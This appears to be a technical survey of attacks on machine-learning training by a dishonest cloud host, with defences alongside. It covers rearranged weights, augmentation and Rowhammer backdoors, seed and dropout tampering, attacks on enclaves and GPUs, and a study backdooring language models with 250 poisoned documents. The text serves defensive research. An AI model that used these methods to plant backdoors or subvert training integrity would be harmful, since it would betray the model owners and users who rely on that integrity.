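Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, damaged networks before training by rearranging their honestly drawn starting weights. For example, take a network with two layers of two units each, where each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if that sum is negative. Both inputs to the network are 1. The first layer's weights are (−2, −1) for one unit and (1, 2) for the other, so the units output 0 and 3. The second layer's weights are (1, −2) and (2, −1), which give sums of −6 and −3, so both units output 0. Both final outputs are 0 for any positive inputs, so the network can't learn. Swapping the first layer's two pairs of weights changes the final outputs to 3 and 6.

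The full attack places negative weights where signals would otherwise pass and leaves a few units active so that the network still learns something. It lowered accuracy from over 98% to about 50% on MNIST and from over 90% to about 50% on Fashion-MNIST. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data. Victims would probably look elsewhere for the cause. Grosse and colleagues reviewed 115 relevant questions on programming forums about networks that failed to learn and found only four whose answers might have exposed the attack.

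An attacker can plant a backdoor through augmentation. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked AugMix, a method that blends each image with randomly transformed copies of itself. Like the attack by Shumailov and colleagues, theirs uses genuine images to imitate a poisoned minibatch, but by choosing the blending proportions. These can vary continuously, so the attacker can improve them step by step instead of testing random minibatches.

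Ten manipulated minibatches were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that had been trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. With 128 images per minibatch, the model gave the attacker's label to 95.8% of images with the trigger, compared with 10.6% without an attack. With 32 images per minibatch, the rate was 84.7%, so larger minibatches helped the attacker by providing more proportions to adjust. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. The attacker's task was easier because the surrogate had the same architecture as the real model. Rance and colleagues' two other attacks are less relevant here because they change labels or add the trigger to the images.

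### Whether the host can deny it

Yuan and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could deny a dropout attack because an honest layer might have dropped the same units by chance, but the probability of this is extremely small. At a rate of 0.5, an honest layer of 100 units drops all of them for a given image about once in 10³⁰ times, whereas sample dropping does this for nearly every target image. An honest layer would keep one particular unit off for 1,000 images in a row about once in 10³⁰¹ times, whereas neuron separation does so routinely. Rearranged weights are also very unlikely to occur by chance. The probability that the smaller half of k weights all land in the attacker's chosen half of the matrix is 1/C(k, k/2), or about 1 in 10²⁹ for 100 weights.

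The denial therefore works only if nobody can find out what the choices were. Yuan and colleagues think recording every dropped unit at every step would take too many resources, and a customer who receives only the finished model has no such record.

A host can deny tampering much more plausibly if it only picks among honestly generated seeds. It can try many, keep the one that suits it, and truthfully say that every number came from a sound generator. But this gives it far less control. Among K seeds, the host can expect to find about one that produces an event of probability 1/K. A billion trials therefore let it dictate only about 30 dropout decisions at a rate of 0.5, whereas the published attacks dictate many thousands. The host could also complete several training runs and deliver the most biased model, though each run would require the full computation. Ganesh and colleagues found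 that fairness varies between honest runs, which suggests that this could be worthwhile.

### Fixing the seed together

The customer and the host can prevent the host from choosing the seed alone by generating it jointly before training. The customer picks a random number u and sends the host a commitment, which is a hash of u and some random padding. The hash hides u and prevents her from changing it later. The host replies with its own number h, and the seed is (u + h) mod m. For example, if u = 9, h = 14 and m = 16, the seed is 7. Because the host chooses h without knowing u, and the customer fixes u before seeing h, neither can steer the result if the other chooses at random.

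If training runs in an enclave, the customer can send u to the enclave encrypted and reveal it to the host only after the run. The host can't predict the minibatches or the dropped units while training is under way. A customer who only wants to convince herself could choose the whole seed. The host's contribution matters if a dispute may go before a third party, because it stops the customer from picking a seed that makes an honest host look bad.

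When parties generate a seed jointly, whoever learns it first can abort the exchange if they dislike the result. The joint procedure for generating privacy noise in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) does not prevent this. A host could get the same effect by crashing a run and requesting a new seed, so a restarted run should keep the old one.

Other designs take the seed from a source that neither party controls. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) uses public, timestamped random bits to set the data order, and *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) uses the previous block of a blockchain. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) instead derives the seed from hashes of the training data and a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Altering one bit of the data changes all the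 starting weights and the entire data order. Picking the number lets developers repeat an experiment with different seeds, but it also lets a dishonest trainer try about 4.3 billion seeds. If the host is the suspect, the customer should pick the number.

A commitment by the trainer alone is weaker. Under the definition in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), the trainer commits to its random numbers and proves that it used them to produce the model. The trainer cannot change the numbers later, but the proof does not show that they were random.

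An auditor can recompute every initial weight, image crop and dropout mask from an agreed seed, so nobody needs to store them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a shared seed to check which examples belong in each minibatch. Spot checks are easy with some generators, such as Philox, which PyTorch uses on GPUs. Philox computes its output from a key and a counter, so the auditor can check step 5,000 without generating the numbers for the first 4,999 steps. The parties also have to agree on the generator and the order of the draws, since PyTorch uses a different generator on CPUs and the same seed would give different numbers there.

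### When the host controls the generator's code

Agreeing on a seed does not prove that the program used it. A host that controls the generator's code can follow the agreed sequence for most draws and substitute its own numbers for the rest. The auditor knows which units the program should have dropped, but must still check which ones it did drop, for example by re-executing parts of the run from the known seed.

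Yuan and colleagues suggest running the generator in an enclave that signs its output, so that the training program can reject unsigned numbers. This assumes that the training program has not been tampered with. The signature would also have to cover each number's intended step and layer, or the host could deliver genuine numbers in a harmful order.

Attestation or a published hash identifies the code but does not show that it is harmless. *Training Witnesses* (2026) treats seeds as part of the recorded training state, commits to a hash of the training code and limits the code's length. The limit leaves no room for a long list of prepared "random" choices, but an instruction to drop the largest outputs takes only a few lines, so someone still has to read the code.

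Reading the generator's code may not be enough if its design contains a backdoor. Dahiya and colleagues cite Dual EC, a backdoored generator that the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard. The security company RSA made it the default in one of its products even though researchers had already raised doubts. Cryptographers have since designed backdoors that hide in the randomness used in training, and proved that no efficient test can find them.

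### RNGGuard and the limits of statistical tests

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that secures the random numbers in existing training programs. It searches a library's source code for every function that depends on the basic random functions, and replaces the insecure ones in memory when the program starts. In static mode, it supplies a generator seeded from /dev/urandom wherever the program doesn't specify one. For private training, it substitutes a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no feasible computation can distinguish from true randomness. In dynamic mode, it collects the numbers in samples of 100 and compares each sample with the intended distribution. It issues a warning if an uncompromised generator would produce such a large deviation less than 1% of the time.

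The table shows the time for one epoch on CIFAR-10.

| Mode | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| Without RNGGuard | 15 s | 55 s |
| Static | 22 s | 16.5% longer |
| Dynamic | 132 s | 571 s |
| Dynamic, with tests running alongside training | Not reported | 374 s |
| Dynamic, alongside training, testing every tenth sequence | Not reported | 108 s |

Static mode has low enough overhead for routine use, and it corrects real mistakes such as predictable seeds. RNGGuard also detected a deliberate attack in which a function drew starting weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. But RNGGuard offers little protection from a supervisor-level adversary. On an unprotected machine, the host controls /dev/urandom and could remove the tool. Even a protected virtual machine may get some of its randomness from the host.

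A more basic weakness of the tests in dynamic mode is that they check how often each value occurs but not where the program uses it. Grosse and colleagues' attack only rearranges the weights, so a test of their distribution gives the same result before and after. A hostile dropout layer could likewise draw good random numbers and then assign the ones that mean "drop" to the units the attacker wants to turn off.

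Small distortions are also hard to detect in small samples. With 100 numbers, the test that RNGGuard applies to continuous distributions warns only if the observed cumulative distribution differs from the intended one by about 0.16 at some point. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, and a generator that has not been tampered with already fails about one test in a hundred.

Dahiya and colleagues altered a few bits in the output of PCG64 to attack a method that adds random noise to an input and certifies how much the input can change before the model's answer does. They did not attack training. They ran the standard test suite of NIST, the US standards agency, on the altered output. The most sensitive tests reliably detected the two stealthiest versions only above about 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100. One version also passed a test for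 the normal distribution on 5,000 samples, yet it exaggerated some certificates sixfold.

Longer samples would expose these altered generators, but not a host that has searched a billion seeds for a favourable one, because that host's numbers are the genuine output of a sound generator.

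## What hardware enclaves protect and what the host can still reach

An enclave that generates its own random seed and shuffles its own data blocks most attacks on data order and random numbers, if the hardware keeps the host out. In 2026 a customer can run the main training program in a process enclave or a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine's protection can also extend to the GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic.

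### The protection on offer

Intel's SGX shields a single process. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) attributes SGX's limited adoption to a complex development model, poor software compatibility and performance overheads. Two newer technologies, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, shield a whole virtual machine, so an ordinary training program can run unmodified on its usual operating system. The memory controller encrypts each confidential virtual machine's private memory with a separate temporary key that the hypervisor never holds.

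Attestation works much as it does for SGX, except that the signed report covers the software that the virtual machine booted. With TDX, an Intel module on the host produces a report on the virtual machine, and a separate quoting enclave signs it with a key that Intel has certified. Anyone who steals that key can sign false reports.

A customer who shields a whole virtual machine must also trust everyone with administrator rights inside it. Companies often run training jobs under Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user. If that administrator works for the cloud provider, the hardware gives the customer little protection from the provider. Their system releases decryption keys only to an application that has passed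 a separate attestation, and stops the guest operating system from dumping memory.

GPUs need their own protection because they can only compute on readable data. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (including the H100 and H200) were the first commercial GPUs with a confidential mode, and its Blackwell GPUs (including the B200 and B300) also have one. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, which checks the GPU before using it. The virtual machine sends a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and hashes of its firmware and configuration. The virtual machine then compares the hashes with reference values from NVIDIA.

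In the GPU's confidential computing mode, a firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and from most of its control registers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) tested the firewall by reading the whole register space of an H100, about 4.2 million locations. Only 1,042 returned a nonzero value, but NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the exposed ones matter.

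### One minibatch from disk to GPU and back

Suppose a hospital trains an image classifier in a confidential virtual machine. The images are stored encrypted on a disk that the host manages. The host can't read them, but it can withhold them or return an old version that still decrypts correctly. *Sigy* (Sridhara, Bertschi et al., 2025) describes such a substitution against a web server in an SGX enclave. The operating system saves a copy of the server's encrypted settings file and waits until an administrator adds an authentication requirement. It then restores the old file and makes the server reload it. A training program that rereads its learning rate from an encrypted file would be vulnerable too, unless it checks the file's version.

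Inside the virtual machine, the program decrypts the images, shuffles them and assembles a minibatch. If the processor works as designed, the host cannot alter the minibatch at this stage, but it can still be altered by the guest operating system, the training software and anyone with administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

The minibatch next has to reach the GPU, which cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine's software therefore encrypts the minibatch and puts it in a staging buffer, a region of memory that the host can also read and write. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data, checks them and decrypts them into protected GPU memory. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys at start-up and advance a counter with every transfer, so the check should fail if the host changes a bit, swaps two minibatches or repeats an old one. The host can still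 destroy or delay the minibatch. Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of this design because much of the code of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, is closed.

The commands that manage the GPU are less well protected than the data. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the command queue's bookkeeping readable and writable. A host might reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the recorded positions in the queue. The signal to the driver that the GPU has finished erasing old data is also unprotected. Gu and colleagues reported these findings to NVIDIA and describe them as a possible partial loss of integrity, but they don't show that a host could use them to choose what a model learns.

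Once the minibatch is inside the GPU, the customer's code and NVIDIA's firmware can change it, but the firewall keeps the host out. Sources disagree on whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's main memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it does, while *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describe that memory as protected by access control alone. The later account is more convincing because Yin and Wang tested Blackwell hardware, whereas the 2025 paper was written without access to it in confidential mode.

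GPUs that train a model together exchange gradients over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On large servers, NVLink runs through switches. Hopper GPUs send the gradients unencrypted, and Gu and colleagues note that an adversary who intercepts traffic at the switches may be able to read or alter it. Hopper's multi-GPU mode gives one customer all the GPUs on the switches and treats the connections as private. This keeps other customers out, but it doesn't protect the gradients from someone who can tamper with the switches.

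Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and lets several customers share the switches, each with a group of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The host still runs the Fabric Manager, the software that programs the switches. Yin and Wang examined this arrangement on a server with eight B300s. The customer could verify the virtual machine and the GPUs and see whether the connections appeared healthy, but could not verify the Fabric Manager's code, its settings or the routing tables that determine where the traffic goes. Yin and Wang report no attack that uses this gap. If the encryption also authenticates the traffic, a host that misroutes gradients can only delay or lose them, which would stall the run in synchronous training.

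The GPU encrypts the results and returns them through the staging buffer, and the virtual machine checks them. The program then encrypts a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and hands it to the host for storage. The host cannot edit the checkpoint, but it can crash the run and supply an older one when training restarts. To detect this, the customer needs a record of which checkpoint is the latest, kept where the host cannot roll it back.

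A planned technology called Trusted I/O would let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link. Linux 6.19 added the first pieces in February 2026. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver 590 still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

### What the protection costs

The overhead depends mainly on how much data crosses between protected components and how often. Computation inside the GPU hardly slows down. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. The path from the virtual machine to the GPU is much slower than usual. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports about 10 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a minibatch of 128 CIFAR-10 images in 32-bit numbers, which takes up only 1.6 megabytes, still crosses in about 0.16 milliseconds.

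Exchanging gradients adds more overhead. GPUs commonly add up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With N GPUs, this takes N − 1 steps to add the pieces and N − 1 more to distribute the totals, so four GPUs need 6 steps and eight need 14. At every step, each GPU has to encrypt what it sends and check what it receives. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that the usual practice of sending gradients in many small packages, which normally saves time, multiplies the encryption and checking. Larger packages reduced the overhead considerably.

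| Work | Hardware and settings | Overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Four GPUs, default package size | 8.7 times as long on average, 41.6 times for GPT-2-XL | Lee and colleagues |
| Training | Four GPUs, larger packages | 3.0 times as long for GPT-2-XL | Lee and colleagues |
| Training | Eight B200s, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s, the same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
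| Training | Eight B200s, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token | 11% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | B200s, tuned software | 1–3% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | B200s, standard software | 30–40% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference | B300 | 13–27% lower throughput | Yin and Wang |
| Inference | H200, batches of 1 to 64 requests | 63% falling to 35% | Schambach and colleagues |

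The inference figures are a poor guide to training because much of the performance loss comes from small, frequent copies between the GPU and the virtual machine as a language model produces each token. Software changes remove most of that loss. The B200 training results are the most relevant to new systems because they include Blackwell's NVLink encryption. Lee and colleagues studied a design in which GPUs encrypt every gradient they exchange, which NVIDIA's software for Hopper does not do.

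None of these figures covers training spread over several servers. Confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and a network card, so gradients have to pass through main memory on both the sending and receiving servers. Asad and Grunseid describe this detour but do not measure its overhead.

### Pauses and page faults

Confidential GPU mode, like the other technologies, does not guarantee availability, so the scheduling attack on asynchronous SGD violates none of their guarantees. A confidential virtual machine makes the attack less precise, because the guest operating system chooses which thread runs on each virtual processor and the host can pause only the virtual processor. Nobody appears to have tested whether this gives the host enough control for the attack to work.

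The host can still use page faults to follow an SGX program's memory accesses, as in the biased-minibatch attack. Confidential virtual machines leak information through similar channels. TDXdown (2024) and TDXploit (2025), two attacks that Gu and colleagues list, let the host run a TDX virtual machine one instruction at a time.

AsyncShock uses page permissions to change what an enclave does. The attacker removes access to a page so that one thread stops at a chosen point, then lets another thread run while the first is stopped. If the program has a synchronisation bug, such as using memory after another thread has released it, this timing triggers the bug.

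### False interrupts and signals

Operating systems and programs register handlers, routines that run when a particular event occurs. A handler often changes the program's state, for example by replacing a bad value after a division by zero. The host normally reports many of these events, so it can also report events that never happened.

Heckler and WeSee, both published in 2024, attack confidential virtual machines by injecting interrupts or exceptions from the hypervisor. In Heckler, the injected interrupt runs an old system-call handler in the guest. The handler changes a value in one of the program's registers, which let the researchers log in without a valid password. In WeSee, the hypervisor fakes the exception that an SEV-SNP guest uses to request the hypervisor's help. The researchers used the guest's response to run their own code in its kernel. An attacker with that much control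 could rewrite the weights while they are in the virtual machine's memory.

Sridhara and colleagues applied the same idea to SGX in an attack they called Sigy. One of their example programs keeps a running mean, and its handler restores the previous mean if a calculation causes an arithmetic error. The program receives 10, 20 and 30 and should finish with a mean of 20. The operating system sends a false arithmetic-error signal during each calculation, so the handler restores the old value every time. The mean stays at 0 even though the enclave's code and memory protection both work correctly.

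The same weakness could affect training. If a program skips any minibatch whose calculation causes an arithmetic error, a host that can fake the error could choose which minibatches the program trains on, much as in the biased-minibatch attack. Sridhara and colleagues attacked a small neural network in a different way, by biasing its output. That attack needed 186 billion false signals in what they consider the worst case for the attacker.

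Whether a program is vulnerable depends on the software around it. Of 14 frameworks for running programs in SGX, seven passed false signals on to the enclave. Newer SGX processors record inside the enclave why it stopped, and Intel's development kit checks a reported exception against that record. Sridhara and colleagues conclude that some programs cannot be protected without giving up functions they need.

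CacheWarp, another attack on Gu and colleagues' list, targets SEV-SNP without using a handler. It makes the processor discard recent changes to a virtual machine's memory, so older values return. In a training program, the lost change could be a weight update.

### Tampering with arithmetic

A host may also influence the enclave's arithmetic. A processor's floating-point unit has a control register that sets the direction of rounding and, in older units, the precision. When a program first enters an SGX enclave, the enclave's start-up code has to reset this register. In *Faulty Point Unit*, Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2022) found that five of the seven SGX runtimes they studied failed to do so properly. Code outside the enclave, even without special privileges, could therefore choose the settings the enclave calculated with.

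A small example shows how rounding could affect training. Suppose a weight starts at 1 and should grow by 0.00000005 at each of 100,000 steps, ending at 1.005. With 24 binary digits of precision, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. If the processor rounds to the nearest number, it discards every update and the weight stays at 1. If it always rounds up, each update adds about 0.00000012 and the weight ends at about 1.012.

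Alder and colleagues could reduce the older floating-point unit's precision from 64 bits to 24 and make a neural network in an enclave misclassify images. For training, the rounding direction would probably matter more, since ordinary 32-bit numbers already have only 24 bits of precision. The attack works only on arithmetic done by the CPU, so it has little effect on a run in which GPUs compute the gradients and update the weights.

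Privileged software has also caused wrong results by lowering a processor's voltage. Plundervolt, an attack published in 2020, produced faulty multiplications inside SGX enclaves this way.

Vendors have fixed many of the specific attacks, but observation through page faults remains possible because the host still manages memory.

| Attack or gap | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Observing page faults | SGX | Open, since it follows from the host's control of memory |
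| AsyncShock | SGX programs with synchronisation bugs | Each developer has to fix the bugs |
| Heckler | TDX and SEV-SNP | Linux restricted the old system-call interrupt in confidential virtual machines |
| WeSee | SEV-SNP | Linux now checks the claimed reason for the exception against the interrupted instruction |
| Sigy | Seven SGX frameworks | Gramine has a patch, and the other vendors were working on fixes in 2025 |
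| CacheWarp | SEV-SNP | AMD issued a microcode update |
| Faulty Point Unit | Five SGX runtimes | Fixed in Intel's SGX-SDK 2.8, OpenEnclave 0.10.0 and the Rust compiler 1.46.0, among others |
| Plundervolt | SGX | Intel disabled the voltage controls through an update that attestation can confirm |
| Unverified switch software | Multi-GPU B300 systems | Open in Yin and Wang's 2026 study |

A fix helps only if it is installed on the machine, so the customer needs to check the firmware and software versions in the attestation report. The first version of a fix can also fail. Alder and colleagues found that the initial floating-point patches in two runtimes still let an attacker turn results into NaN, the value that marks an invalid calculation.

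### A temporary memory fault that becomes a backdoor

A memory fault can do lasting damage if it occurs during training. *DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy et al., 2024) planted backdoors by flipping 11 to 49 bits in a model's weights while the victim was fine-tuning it. The attack used Rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that cells in a neighbouring row lose charge and change value. Similar faults in a finished model disappear when the owner reloads the weights from disk, but during training, the training program keeps updating the altered weights and eventually saves them as part of the model.

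A flipped bit can be hard for training to undo. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.015625 (2⁻⁶) into 0.25 (2⁻²). The fine-tuning runs used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00002, and Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Returning to the old value would take nearly 12,000 steps, even if every step moved the weight in the right direction.

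The attacker must choose the bits without seeing the victim's weights. Cai and colleagues assume that the victim starts from a public model and that the attacker has 5% of the victim's training data. The attacker fine-tunes five copies of the public model, then looks for a trigger and a set of bit flips that work in all of them. The flips strengthen the network's response to the trigger until it resembles the response to real images of the target label. Because further training weakens the backdoor, the attacker repeats the search at later points in training and schedules more flips. The first round needs the most flips, and later rounds often need only one or two.

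To flip bits on schedule, the attacker first finds memory cells that flip reliably. It releases the pages containing those cells just before the victim's program requests memory for its weights, so that Linux assigns those pages to the victim. It then monitors the processor's cache to track the progress of training and flips each group of bits at about the scheduled time.

The table shows averages over ten fine-tuning runs by the victim. "Trigger alone" is how often the trigger produced the attacker's label in a model without bit flips.

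| Network and task | Bits flipped | Trigger alone | Trigger after the attack | Accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% | 99.8%, 99.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% | 80.3%, 80.2% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% | 98.4%, 98.3% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% | 85.8%, 85.5% |

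The attack's average success rate was 97.8%, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The attack was less reliable when the victim's settings differed from the attacker's. With another optimizer and a higher learning rate, success on house numbers fell to 58.0%. When the attacker had only 1% of the training data, success on CIFAR-10 fell to 47.8%. Extra fine-tuning on clean data after the attack did little to remove the backdoors, lowering success by at most 1.3 points in the two cases Cai and colleagues tried.

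In tests, a defence that keeps every weight within the original range for its layer reduced the attack's success rate to 17.7% on traffic signs and 61.7% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who planned for the limit raised the rate back above 91% on both, but needed about three times as many bit flips.

The attacker in these experiments was an unprivileged process on the same machine. An adversary who controls the host operating system would find some steps easier because they decide which physical pages the victim receives. On an unprotected machine, they could rewrite the weights directly, so they would need to induce memory faults only if an enclave blocked that access.

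Nobody appears to have tested whether an enclave would stop DeepVenom. Memory encryption alone should make the attack much less precise. With the usual methods, flipping one bit of ciphertext scrambles a whole 16-byte block when the processor decrypts it. Four neighbouring 32-bit weights would take unpredictable values, which might ruin the model but would be very unlikely to plant a chosen backdoor. If the hardware also stores an authentication code with the data, it can detect the change and stop the program, so the attacker achieves only a denial of service. Asad and Grunseid describe confidential virtual machines as able to detect corrupted memory, but they did not test this, and products differ. SEV-SNP stops the host from writing to a guest's pages but keeps no authentication code that would expose a flipped bit.

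GPU memory may be easier to attack if only a firewall protects it, because a bit flip would change the weight exactly as the attacker intended. Cai and colleagues ran their full attack only on fine-tuning in a computer's main memory. For GPUs, they simulated the faults by flipping bits in software, and the success rates differed by less than 1.4 percentage points. A real attack would also have to overcome the error correction in data-centre GPUs, which repairs single flipped bits.

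### Physical access and forged attestation

Physical attacks published in 2025 undermine attestation. BadRAM forges SEV-SNP attestation by altering the chip that tells the computer how large a memory module is, which creates hidden second addresses for protected memory. AMD responded with firmware updates. Three other attacks place a circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. Battering RAM uses a board costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses on DDR4 machines, and it works against SGX and SEV-SNP. WireTap records DDR4 traffic and recovers the key that signs an SGX machine's reports. TEE.fail extends this approach to newer DDR5 machines with TDX, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an attacker can tell when contents repeat.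 With a stolen signing key, an attacker can produce a valid report for an enclave that does not exist, and the customer then sends her data to an unprotected machine. TEE.fail also uses forged reports to get around NVIDIA's GPU protection, which depends on a genuine confidential virtual machine. Installing an interposer requires opening the server, and the full attacks also need control of its privileged software. A remote intruder therefore cannot carry them out alone, but a dishonest provider could, and so could an employee with access to both the data centre and its software. Intel and AMD treat interposer attacks as outside what their products promise to stop, so a customer who relies on attestation also has to trust whoever controls physical access to the servers.

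## Why defences against poisoned data and faulty workers fall short

Most defences for training assume an attacker with far less access than a supervisor-level adversary. Defences against data poisoning assume an outsider who can plant examples in the training set but has no access to the machine. Defences against Byzantine workers assume that only a minority of workers are faulty or malicious. A host that tampers with the schedule, the data order or the random numbers fits neither assumption, because it alters no examples and can affect every worker at once.

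### What an outsider can do with 250 documents

Developers of language models collect much of their text from the public web, so an outsider can poison a model by publishing documents. Earlier research measured the attacker's contribution as a percentage of the training data. Large models looked safer by that measure because they train on more text, so the attacker would have to supply more.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that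 amount, which made eight configurations. For each configuration, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every run with three seeds, for 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To detect it, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output (a measure of how improbable a text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

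The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. When they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

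An outsider could plausibly place 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that sufficed to backdoor the largest model. But the backdoors in the study were simple, and the researchers did not test whether they survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the Pythia experiment, the backdoor gradually weakened over at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean data.

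### How the host's position differs

| | Outsider who poisons data | Supervisor-level adversary |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Training examples | The schedule, data order, random numbers or bits in memory; without an enclave, anything |
| When the attacker acts | Before training, often before the developer collects the data | During training, up to the last step |
| Can the attacker react to the run? | No | Yes, by watching memory accesses and timing |
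| What limits the attacker's effort | The number of examples that reach the training set | The enclave's protection, the threads and minibatches available, and the risk of discovery |
| What evidence remains | The poisoned examples, if the developer keeps the data | Records of the run, which the host may control |

The outsider writes the documents without knowing where in the run they will fall, and their position can matter. In the Pythia experiment, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a minibatch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. A host that sets the data order could spread the same documents over more steps, or move them to the end of training, where no clean data would follow. Nobody appears to have tested how far this control would reduce the 250 documents needed.

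The host also has the advantage of moving second. Souly and colleagues justify publishing their results partly by arguing that a poisoner moves first, so the defender can inspect the dataset and the model afterwards. When the host is the attacker, the customer commits to the data and code first, and the host sees both before choosing how to interfere. The customer can still inspect the finished model, but searching the dataset will reveal nothing.

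The evidence for the outsider's attack comes from much larger models than the evidence for the scheduling, ordering and dropout attacks, which mostly targeted small image classifiers.

### A hash of the dataset

A customer can hash her dataset before training and have the enclave program check the copy it loads, which exposes any added, removed or altered example. For this reason, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that attesting the starting data blocks conventional poisoning by the host. They expect a provider to serve a public collection such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from its own disks to save bandwidth. The check is especially useful when the provider supplies part of the data in this way, and the customer can compare the provider's copy with a published hash.

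The hash identifies a stored file but not the order in which the program reads it, and the model depends on that order. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 can be read in about 10²¹³²³⁶ different orders, all consistent with the same hash. The hash also does not show that the program used each image once per epoch. Even a separate hash for each image would not expose a host that delivered one genuine image twice and withheld another, so the program still needs to shuffle the images internally.

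Hashing also does not protect against an outsider who added the 250 documents before the customer computed the hash, because the hash then covers those documents along with the rest of the collection.

### Partition-and-vote certificates

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, limits the influence of any poisoned examples in the training set. The program divides the training set into many parts, using a hash of each example to assign it to a part, and trains a separate model on each one. The models then vote on how to classify a new image. Adding or removing one training example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

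Suppose 240 models vote on a picture, with 160 for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 20 for other labels. Each model that switches from "cat" to "dog" narrows the gap by two, so "cat" still leads by 111 to 109 after 49 switches and ties with "dog" after 50. The certificate for this picture therefore guarantees the answer against about 50 added or removed examples, whatever they contain. Altering an example can count as two changes, because the example leaves one part and may join another.

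The guarantee assumes honest training. A model whose part of the data contains no poisoned examples must vote as it would have without the attack, so the same data must always produce the same model. A host that runs all 240 training jobs can break this condition in each of them by changing the data order, the seeds or the schedule. It needs to change only about 50 votes, and because it poisons no examples, these changes don't count towards the 50 poisoned examples that the guarantee allows.

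The attack can even strengthen the certificate, because the certified number of poisoned examples depends on the margin of the vote, which an adversary who controls training can widen. If the host biased most of the models towards "cat", the vote might be 220 to 10, and the same formula would certify the answer against about 105 poisoned examples.

The method still protects against outsiders, and the same arithmetic covers dishonest hosts if no single host trains too many of the models. If the 240 models are split equally among six providers, one hostile provider controls 40 votes. In the worst case it moves all 40 from "cat" to the runner-up, which changes the count from 160–60 to 120–100, and "cat" still wins. Two hostile providers could change 80 votes and reverse the result. The customer would have to count the votes on a machine she trusts.

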